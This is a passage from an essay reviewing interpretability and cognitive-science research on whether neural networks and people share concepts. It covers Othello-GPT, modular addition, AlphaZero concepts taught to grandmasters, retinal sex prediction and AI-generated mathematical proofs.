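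Agreement between vision networks and language models improved when Koepke and colleagues replaced short captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows, with longer ones. But it stopped improving after 100 to 250 words and remained well below the agreement between two vision networks. The researchers borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, meaning the world as a particular creature perceives it. A tick's Umwelt consists largely of warmth, and a bat's of echoes. If vision networks and language models have different Umwelten, their different inputs have led to different concepts, because each type of network groups things by what is prominent in its own data.

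Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models that did better on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with vision networks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think poor captions are partly responsible. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with vision networks was 0.46 with short, untidy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 with careful captions that people had written to describe the pictures. It was still 0.59 when the careful captions were cut to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with performance on a mathematics test, where knowing what things look like presumably matters less.

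With good captions, the best pairs of vision and language networks scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same type. Some of these pairs, though not trained to match each other, agreed better than the two halves of CLIP, which was trained on pictures together with their captions. Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions, out of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120, captured most of the agreement on the Wikipedia data. But their collections had only 1,024 pairs, so the results concern broad agreement and are compatible with Koepke's finding that the details differ.

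### What agreement between networks can prove

Even perfect agreement would not show what the networks had represented. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that such measures cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Two programs trained on the horse photographs described earlier might both respond to "a horse or a photographer's tag". They would agree, but neither would have a representation of horses alone. To find out what a representation is about, researchers also have to study what the network uses it for.

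It is also unclear what the networks are supposed to be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on this, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* rejects the Platonic reading. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint in terms of the probabilities of events in the world, but those probabilities are not a representation, so it is hard to see how a representation could become identical to them.

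The more serious problem in asking whether separate minds find the same ideas is that these networks are not very separate. People took the photographs, chose their subjects, and wrote the captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often set out to build systems that reason like humans, which could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks. A network trained only to forecast horse races might do better with a shortcut, or with categories useful only for that task.

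### Comparing networks with people

Psychologists often study people's concepts with an odd-one-out task. Someone looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the others. Shown a tomato, a red ball and a cucumber, a person who attends to appearance will probably pick the cucumber, and one who thinks about food will pick the ball. From many such choices, researchers can work out which properties people use to judge similarity and how much each one matters.

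Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million human judgements in which people saw pictures of three objects, from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out. They gave a vision network, VGG-16, the same task with 24,102 pictures of the same objects. For each of 20 million sets of three pictures, they calculated how similar the network's numbers were for each pair, and counted the picture left out of the most similar pair as the odd one out. If tomato and ball scored 0.8, tomato and cucumber 0.6, and ball and cucumber 0.2, the cucumber would be the odd one out.

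They then looked for the fewest dimensions that would predict the choices, where a dimension is a property that objects have to varying degrees. People's choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70. Raters judged that most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, such as food or technology. Many of the network's dimensions concerned how things look, such as round, green or stringy, or mixed the two, as in "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same leaning towards appearance.

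VGG-16 dates from 2014, so newer networks may behave differently. It was trained to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people had chosen, yet it still relied more on appearance than people do. Colle worries that networks will inherit human categories from human labels. Here the labels determined the answers the network had to give, but it could still group things internally in many different ways.

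A network's dimension can also look more human than it is. Mahner and colleagues generated new pictures that scored highly on a dimension, and these generally fitted the name people had given it. But when they compared the network's dimensions directly with human ones, they found that the network's only approximated the human ones and differed from them substantially.

Making networks bigger does not seem to solve this. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a vision network's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements, while the training data and task mattered much more. Networks represented some human concepts well, including food and animals, and others poorly, such as royal and sports-related objects. So even if Huh and colleagues are right that strong vision networks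 converge, they do not necessarily become more like us.

But Muttenthaler and colleagues found that much of the difference was easy to correct. They used one set of human judgements to learn a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the numbers that a network produces. This substantially improved the network's match with two other sets of judgements. The network must already have contained much of the information that people use but weighted it differently, which is a milder difference than lacking a concept. Similarly, a cook and a botanist may both know that a tomato is red, edible and full of seeds, and disagree only about which of these facts matters for sorting it.

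*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested whether the concepts of Llama 3, a language model, could predict people's similarity ratings and odd-one-out choices. It emphasises the likeness between the model's concepts and people's, but also reports that they diverge on dimensions that depend on vision. Vision networks give appearance more weight than people do, while a model trained on text has the most trouble with appearance. Both differences follow from the data the networks learned from.

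### Addition on a circle

Two minds can share a concept and still use different methods. Addition is a widely shared concept, but a small neural network has learned to do it in a way that no school teaches. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Nanda and colleagues trained this network to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13.

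The network received examples of correct sums but no rules. It soon got every training example right but did badly on new sums, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers had included a penalty for large internal numbers, which favours compact solutions. By switching off different parts of the network, they found that a general method had gradually formed alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped as training removed those answers.

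The method treats each number as a rotation. A full turn of 360 degrees corresponds to 113, so 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. The network does not need to divide by 113 to find the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

It stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, which give the height and the horizontal position of a point on the circle. It then combines them with the formulas that pupils learn in trigonometry. If α and β are the two angles,

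$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Finally, it scores every possible answer c by how close it lies to the sum of a and b:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Here k is the frequency, the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. If arithmetic were exact, one circle with a frequency of 1 would be enough, since only the correct answer scores exactly 1. But with 113 numbers on one circle, the answer next to the correct one scores 0.998, so a tiny error could make a wrong answer score highest. At a frequency of 2, neighbouring numbers are twice as far apart, but the numbers go round twice, so 69 lands almost on top of 13.

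Adding the scores from several circles solves both problems. The network used five frequencies, but the four in this table only illustrate how wrong answers to 55 + 71 end up with lower scores than the correct one.

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 20 | Frequency 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.443 | −0.935 | 1.500 |
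| 15 | 0.994 | 0.975 | −0.608 | 0.750 | 2.111 |
| 69 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.180 | 1.027 |

A wrong answer may do well on one or two circles, but only the correct one scores 1 on all of them.

Beckmann and Queloz think the network has grasped the principle that connects all these sums. It has learned more than a list of answers, since it can do sums that were never in its training data. But it cannot answer every what-if question. It would need new training to do sums on a loop of 100 numbers, whereas a person who understood the method would just divide the circle differently. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding, which is fixed by training, crystallised. They contrast it with fluid understanding, the ability to work out a new principle on the spot.

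The machine found a strange way to add, but people can understand it because all its parts are familiar. Researchers recognised the trigonometry, and a patient student could use the method to add 55 and 71 with a protractor.

### Addition by several routes at once

Large language models add ordinary numbers in a less tidy way. Beckmann and Queloz describe research into how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59. One route estimated the sum at about 92, another determined that the last digit was 5, and a third that the last two digits were 95. The model combined these results and answered 95.

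People do something similar when they check a bill by estimating the total and then looking at the last digit. But they usually do these things one after the other, and know they are doing them. At school they learn to add the units, carry the one and then add the tens. Beckmann and Queloz think the routes that track the final digits somewhat resemble carrying, but the rough estimate has no counterpart in the school method.

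Asking a language model how it adds is not a reliable way to find out. Its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the one, so it could give that explanation even if it had used a different method. Human experts, such as the stock market analysts described earlier, can also misdescribe their own reasoning. Researchers have to check both kinds of explanation against the process that produced the answer.

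### How researchers nearly misread Othello-GPT

The network that learned to play Othello shows how easily people can mistake an unfamiliar way of organising information for an unreadable one. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves does not directly show which colour is on each square.

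Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, yet nearly all the moves it produced were legal. This was still true when they left out of training every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and then tested the model on those games. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers then tried to find out whether the model kept track of the board or relied on superficial patterns in the lists.

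They used probes. A probe is a small separate program that tries to read a particular fact, such as whether a square holds a black disc, from a network's internal numbers. A linear probe does this in the simplest way, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

Here **x** is the list of internal numbers, **w** is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means the fact holds. The probe learns its weights from positions where the researchers already know the answer.

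Li and colleagues used probes to look for "black", "white" and "empty". Linear probes made many errors, but more complicated ones did much better, with error rates as low as 1.7%. These results left room for doubt, because a complicated probe might compute some of the answer itself. A sceptic could compare the model to a climate simulation. An expert can find jet streams in the simulation's output, but nobody would say that the simulation understands them.

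Nanda and colleagues then used probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With these categories, simple linear probes could recover the whole board almost perfectly.

A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. If the model stores whose disc it is as one number and whose turn it is as another, neither number alone gives the colour, and no weighted sum of the two can separate black from white in all four cases. A linear probe for the original category "black" is therefore bound to struggle, even though the model's representation of the board is simple. Using "mine" and "yours" is also sensible because the rules are the same for both players, so the model needs to learn them only once.

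To check that the model used this information, the researchers altered its internal numbers as if a disc had changed sides or disappeared. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Beckmann and Queloz also found that the directions representing neighbouring squares lay next to each other, roughly reproducing the grid. They treat this finding as preliminary because the probing method might produce part of the pattern.

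The model's representation of the board had a simple human equivalent, one that every player uses, but the first probes did not find it. Anyone who had stopped there might have concluded that no such equivalent existed. Fazi's claim that networks form abstractions with no counterpart in human experience could be wrong in the same way, because people may not have tried the right counterpart yet.

But the case does not prove that every unreadable representation will turn out this way. A probe can look only for categories that someone has thought of and can label. Nanda and colleagues succeeded because a human idea fitted the network's representation. If a network used a category that no person had ever had, the probes would keep failing, and researchers could not tell whether the category was new to people or they had just guessed badly.

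### Many mechanisms side by side

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to distinguish three tiers of understanding, each of which involves grasping connections. At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a network links the many appearances of one thing. Their example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge, so the feature affected what the model wrote.

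The next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board. The top tier is principled understanding, in which a network replaces separate facts with a rule that generates them. The addition network is the clearest case. These tiers describe human understanding equally well, so a defender of the single-kind view could adopt them unchanged.

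Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that language models differ from people in how the tiers combine. A language model keeps its crude methods when it learns a better one, and runs a "motley mix" of mechanisms in parallel, including memorised text, shallow rules of thumb and general procedures. Even Othello-GPT has some rules that apply only when someone plays a particular square, and others that favour edge squares late in the game. Towards the end of a game it seems to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough.

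A worse mechanism can also override a good one. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. Language models contained a circuit that processed the logical form correctly. But they were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one about apples being fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the statements sounded.

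People make this mistake too, and they also rely on rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz answer that people can notice a shortcut and override it, and try to explain as much as possible with a few principles. They consider this effort a mark of mature understanding and a reason to trust it. They argue that because a language model does not make this effort, even a long record of correct answers does not show whether the answers came from a principle or from many shortcuts.

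This is a good reason for caution about a model's next answer, but a weaker reason for saying that the model has another kind of understanding. When the general mechanism determines the answer, the model grasps a connection that people also grasp, and when a shortcut determines it, the model may not have understood at all. This mixture is unlike an expert's mind, but neither part of it is a new kind of understanding. The case for a different kind of understanding would be stronger if the many mechanisms together could answer what-if questions that no single compact principle could. Mitchell and Krakauer raised a possibility of this sort, but none of these experiments tested it.

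### What an unfamiliar concept would look like

These studies establish that machines and people differ in their inputs and methods and, modestly, in their concepts. Networks weigh appearance more heavily than people do, and they arrange the members of a category differently depending on whether they learned from pictures or text. People can describe these differences, and a simple reweighting removes some of them. None of the studies found a concept that people could not understand, so they offer no evidence that machines and people differ in what they can understand.

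They were not well designed to find one, however. Probes need labels that people supply, and researchers can most easily report the features they can name. Finding a pattern without a name would not be enough evidence either. In Mahner's study, raters marked about 9% of the network's dimensions as unclear, but also about 7% of the human ones, so people evidently sort things by properties that other people cannot readily name.

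Better evidence would come from networks trained on data less shaped by human concepts. For example, researchers could train several networks on measurements from sensors attached to horses, with different horses and sensors for each network, and check whether the same unnamed pattern appeared in all of them. They could then alter the pattern inside each network, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello board, to see whether correct forecasts depended on it. If the pattern also supported correct answers about new conditions, such as softer ground, and no combination of known concepts could reproduce it, the networks would have a concept that people lacked. If such patterns kept turning out to be familiar concepts in an unfamiliar form, as "mine" and "yours" did, the view that there is only one kind of understanding would gain support.

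Researchers would have to be careful before concluding that a network lacked familiar concepts. A race network might have no feature for a fast stride but a very clear one for a stride faster than the other runners'. It might not represent nervousness but still represent how far a horse has departed from its usual behaviour. Trainers would immediately recognise both ideas, but researchers would find them only if they thought to look for them.

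Even if the pattern passed every test, it would not prove that machines can grasp concepts people are unable to learn. Comparing representations can show that people do not have a concept, but testing whether they can learn it requires having people try.

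## Whether people can learn what a machine has found

If people can learn a concept that a machine found, the concept was new to them but not beyond them. To test whether people can learn it, researchers have to extract the concept from the machine, teach it to someone, and check whether the learner can apply it to new cases. They have done all three with chess.

### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

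AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program for concepts that people did not have, then tried to teach those concepts to grandmasters.

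Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task. They assume that the network represents each concept as a weighted sum of its internal numbers, as did the work that used linear probes on Othello-GPT. But training a probe requires labelled examples, and people can't label examples of a concept they don't have.

They solved this problem by using AlphaZero's own preferences. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations and picks the most promising. If an idea lies behind the choice, it should be more strongly present in the positions along the chosen continuation than in those along an inferior one. For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for a list of weights **v** that satisfied

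$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\ \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \,\ge\, \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here **z**⁺ is the list of internal numbers after t moves of the chosen continuation, and **z**⁻ is the list after t moves of the inferior one. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values leaves most weights at zero, so each concept depends on only a few internal numbers.

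Suppose the network had three internal numbers, with values of 5, 2 and 7 on the chosen line and 1, 2 and 9 on the inferior one. A weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the others gives scores of 5 and 1, so this concept is more present in the chosen line. (Setting every weight to 0 would also satisfy the condition as written, so a working version needs the difference to exceed some positive margin.) If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

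They focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 60% against the other. Any difference between them was something the program had learned late in training.

Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained copies on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to distinguish learning the concept from getting better at chess in general. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

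The researchers tested whether a concept was new by comparing how well they could reconstruct it from AlphaZero's games and from those of human grandmasters. This eliminated 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

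| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but by the usual formula, any set of whole-number changes that fits these results gives an error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than an error of 0.12 would imply.

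In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, which tempted Black to push a pawn at it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. White can then give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and still come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would be losing. On puzzles of this type, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

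A player who follows this explanation knows what the detour is for and what would change without it, so the player is doing more than copying a move. But Schut and colleagues say it may not be clear what the puzzles illustrating this concept have in common. The grandmasters may have learned one concept, several related tricks, or just a greater readiness to consider moves that break the usual principles. The researchers mention this last possibility, but they think top players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for surprising moves. They could have tested for it by having a second group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, but they used this kind of control only when teaching networks.

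Because of this filtering, the grandmasters saw only concepts that a network could learn from examples. If AlphaZero has concepts that no student could learn this way, the researchers would have discarded them along with the noise. The study can therefore show that people can learn some of a machine's new concepts, but it cannot estimate how many they cannot learn. The 97.6% figure does not measure this either, because the students at that stage were networks and many of the discarded candidates were probably useless to anyone.

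The most interesting result would be a concept that a network could learn from examples and people could not. The grandmasters did not improve on five of the concepts, but four puzzles before teaching and four after are too few to show whether people can learn them. Even if teaching doubled someone's chance of solving each puzzle, from 25% to 50%, that person would show no improvement on about a third of the concepts.

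*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preliminary version of the study, concluded that AlphaZero's additional knowledge was ultimately not beyond human grasp. The results support this for some of the concepts that passed the filters, but not for all of AlphaZero's knowledge.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs, and nobody chose in advance which ideas they would encounter. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. If the player's move left a 52% chance and the program's would have left 55%, the player's move was three percentage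 points worse.

By this measure, professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

This is good evidence that people can benefit from what programs have found, but it does not show how much those people understand. A professional who memorises the openings that programs favour will score well even if she cannot explain why they work. Memorised sequences are less useful in the middle of a game, when the position no longer matches any she has studied, so improvement there would be better evidence of understanding. Other changes in professional Go over the same years, such as better training, could also have contributed to the improvement.

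Programs still beat the best professionals. Some of their advantage may come from ideas that people cannot learn, but it could also come from examining far more positions and making fewer slips. To separate these explanations, researchers could let professionals use a program that searched ahead but did not evaluate positions. If the professionals were still much weaker, speed alone would not explain the gap.

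### Reading a person's sex from the eye

Chess and Go players knew there was more to learn about their games, but eye specialists had no reason to think that a photograph of the retina would show whether a patient was a man or a woman. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could identify a patient's sex from such photographs. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari and colleagues, 2025), the network had learned from nearly 1.8 million images, and tests indicate that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task.

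Researchers measured the network's success by the area under the curve, or AUC. An AUC of 0.97 means that, given a random photograph of a man's retina and a random one of a woman's, the network will tell which is which 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then obtained an AUC of 0.93, but their network was right on only 78.6% of photographs from a separate source. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, obtained an AUC of 0.80 with a varied group of patients. The photographs evidently contain a cue, but it is less dependable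 than it seemed from the original figure.

Researchers have identified part of the cue. Korot and colleagues suggest that the network relies on the fovea, the small pit that provides the sharpest vision. Another group measured features that eye doctors could already describe. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) reports that a weighted combination of these features predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. In women, the place where the optic nerve enters the eye was more oval, one artery ran closer to the fovea, and the retina looked greener and bluer.

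An earlier study by Delavari and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), turned what a network had learned into a lesson for doctors. The researchers trained the network to classify photographs of retinas by sex, looked at visualisations of what affected its answers, and listed 14 possible differences between men and women. Nine of the 14 were significant in new photographs, and five of those nine were significant again in another set. For instance, men had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic nerve.

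The researchers then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for the differences. Before the training, they did no better than chance or than people without medical expertise. Afterwards they did significantly better. Colle hopes for something similar with horses.

The known features may account for only part of what the networks use. An AUC of 0.78 is well below 0.93 or 0.97, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the studies involved different groups of people. The remainder could be a subtle pattern that people cannot see, or many small differences that a computer adds up more accurately. Learning to recognise longer vessels also doesn't explain why men have them. Doctors would have to link the differences to hormones, body size or some other cause. Few people have much reason to make the effort, because doctors can usually find a patient's sex in the medical record.

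### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples because neither the researchers nor AlphaZero could describe the concepts well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think people will need new words for such concepts (*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, 2025). They call the chess concepts "alien, but learnable", and argue that familiar labels can mislead. In 2017, for example, researchers found a number inside a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new term, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the network's concept may differ from ours.

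A useful word leaves out most details without becoming too general. "Doomscrolling," for example, covers many occasions but still has a specific meaning. A complete list of a network's calculations would be too detailed to use, while "the network plays well" would be too vague.

One objection is that people can already describe anything with the words they have, if only at length. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but point out how hard it would be to talk about houses without the word "house", let alone to invent "houseboat". Someone who thinks there is only one kind of understanding could accept both points. In that case the new words would save time and help people think, but people wouldn't understand anything they couldn't have understood without them.

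People can have a word for a concept without understanding it, as with "gloobish". Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend naming concepts just beyond what people know, which they can learn with some help. This is sensible advice for teachers, but like the filter in the chess study, it directs attention away from the concepts that would show a limit to what people can learn.

Language models can learn new words too. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model. They put the word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and paired each request with an answer that had a particular property, such as being a single sentence. Training adjusted only the numbers that represent the new word, until the word alone made the model produce answers with that property.

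They then asked the model what the word meant. To test its description, they put the description into the request in place of the word and checked whether it had the same effect. They measured the effect as the share of the gap it closed between the model's usual answers and the training examples:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{x - x_{\text{usual}}}{x_{\text{training}} - x_{\text{usual}}}$$

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of this word, "lack" was among its suggestions. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average to 15.8 sentences, 65% of the way to the training examples' average. "Lack" also made answers from Gemini, a larger Google model, much shorter. The table gives results for three of the seven properties the researchers tested.

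| Property of the answers | New word | Model's own description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means brevity to these models but not to people. Anyone who has seen a few "lack answers" can learn this use of the word in a minute, even though it sounds alien, so the difference is one of vocabulary.

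The word for wrong answers shows a risk of relying on a model's own explanations, which can work well as instructions to the model and still teach people the wrong idea. The model described such answers as incomplete, incoherent or even a random assortment of characters. When put into a request, this description was more effective than the new word at producing wrong answers. But it would mislead a person, because an answer can be complete, coherent and wrong.

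These experiments provide little evidence about whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because the researchers chose properties that people already understood. They also tried one that people would find harder to recognise, which was whether a stronger model would give an answer a higher probability. A new word could convey this property, but again the learner was a language model. To test people, researchers would have to show them answers with and without the property and see whether they could sort new ones.

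### What a language model can report

Language models can put some of what they represent into words, and researchers have begun to work out which part. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several of Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they looked for an internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They did this by calculating

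$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here h with the subscripts ℓ and t stands for the model's internal numbers at layer ℓ when it processes token t, and h with "final" stands for those at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the earlier numbers shifts the later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 texts to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the effects of a single text. Since the last layer determines the model's output, they could then work out which words any internal state tended to make the model produce.

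They used this to split the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport, into these word patterns and a remainder. The word patterns typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation, but they largely determined what the model reported. In one test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. When it was about to answer "soccer", the researchers replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, and it answered "rugby". The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the word-pattern part of the representations, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

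Other tasks hardly depended on the word patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

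The figure of over 90% describes how a language model represents concepts that have ordinary names. That share may include many details about sports that people could describe, so the finding does not show that over 90% of what the model represents cannot be put into words. The method also finds only concepts whose names are single tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as two separate words, and a concept that takes a sentence to explain may not show up at all.

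The model can also bring information into the reportable part when a task requires it. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place. The word patterns contained no numbers, because the model held the information about length in another form. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered correctly.

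Even if a model could never report some of its processing, people might still learn about it. A cyclist cannot say how she keeps her balance, but engineers can study how a bicycle stays upright. Researchers worked out how the small network adds numbers on a circle, and they did not need it to describe its own processing. The finding about self-reports is a reason not to rely on a machine to teach its own concepts, but it does not show that people cannot learn any of them.

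### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics is currently the hardest case for people who think we can learn whatever machines find, because a computer can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs written in a formal language, using a small core program to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the core program works correctly and the formal statement expresses the theorem, the theorem is true, even if nobody has followed the proof.

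The best-known precedent is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some map needs a fifth colour and considering the smallest such map. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that each arrangement could be shrunk to give a smaller map, and that any four-colouring of the smaller map could be used to colour the original with four colours. Since the smaller map would need only four colours, the original would too, which contradicts the assumption that it needs a fifth.

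Mathematicians understand this strategy, but nobody could follow every case by hand. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant could check from beginning to end. That settled most remaining doubts about whether the proof was correct, but it did not give a shorter explanation of why four colours are enough. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the original proof was controversial because people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, and that doubts about its correctness played little part.

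Appel and Haken at least knew the plan of their proof, because they had devised it, but AI systems now produce proofs whose plans no person devised. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, grouped into 372 families. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

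According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists some exceptions, including the work related to the Riemann hypothesis, which people also edited to make it easier to read.

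Verification had only just begun in the days after the release. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. People had to check the rest by reading the proofs carefully. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them, and The Free Press Journal reports that nobody has independently verified OpenAI's claims.

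The early reactions were mostly about evidence and credit. The Indian Express mentions calls for more transparency, independent verification and proper acknowledgement of earlier human work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. These are reasons to doubt how OpenAI got the results, but they don't show that experts who studied the proofs failed to understand them.

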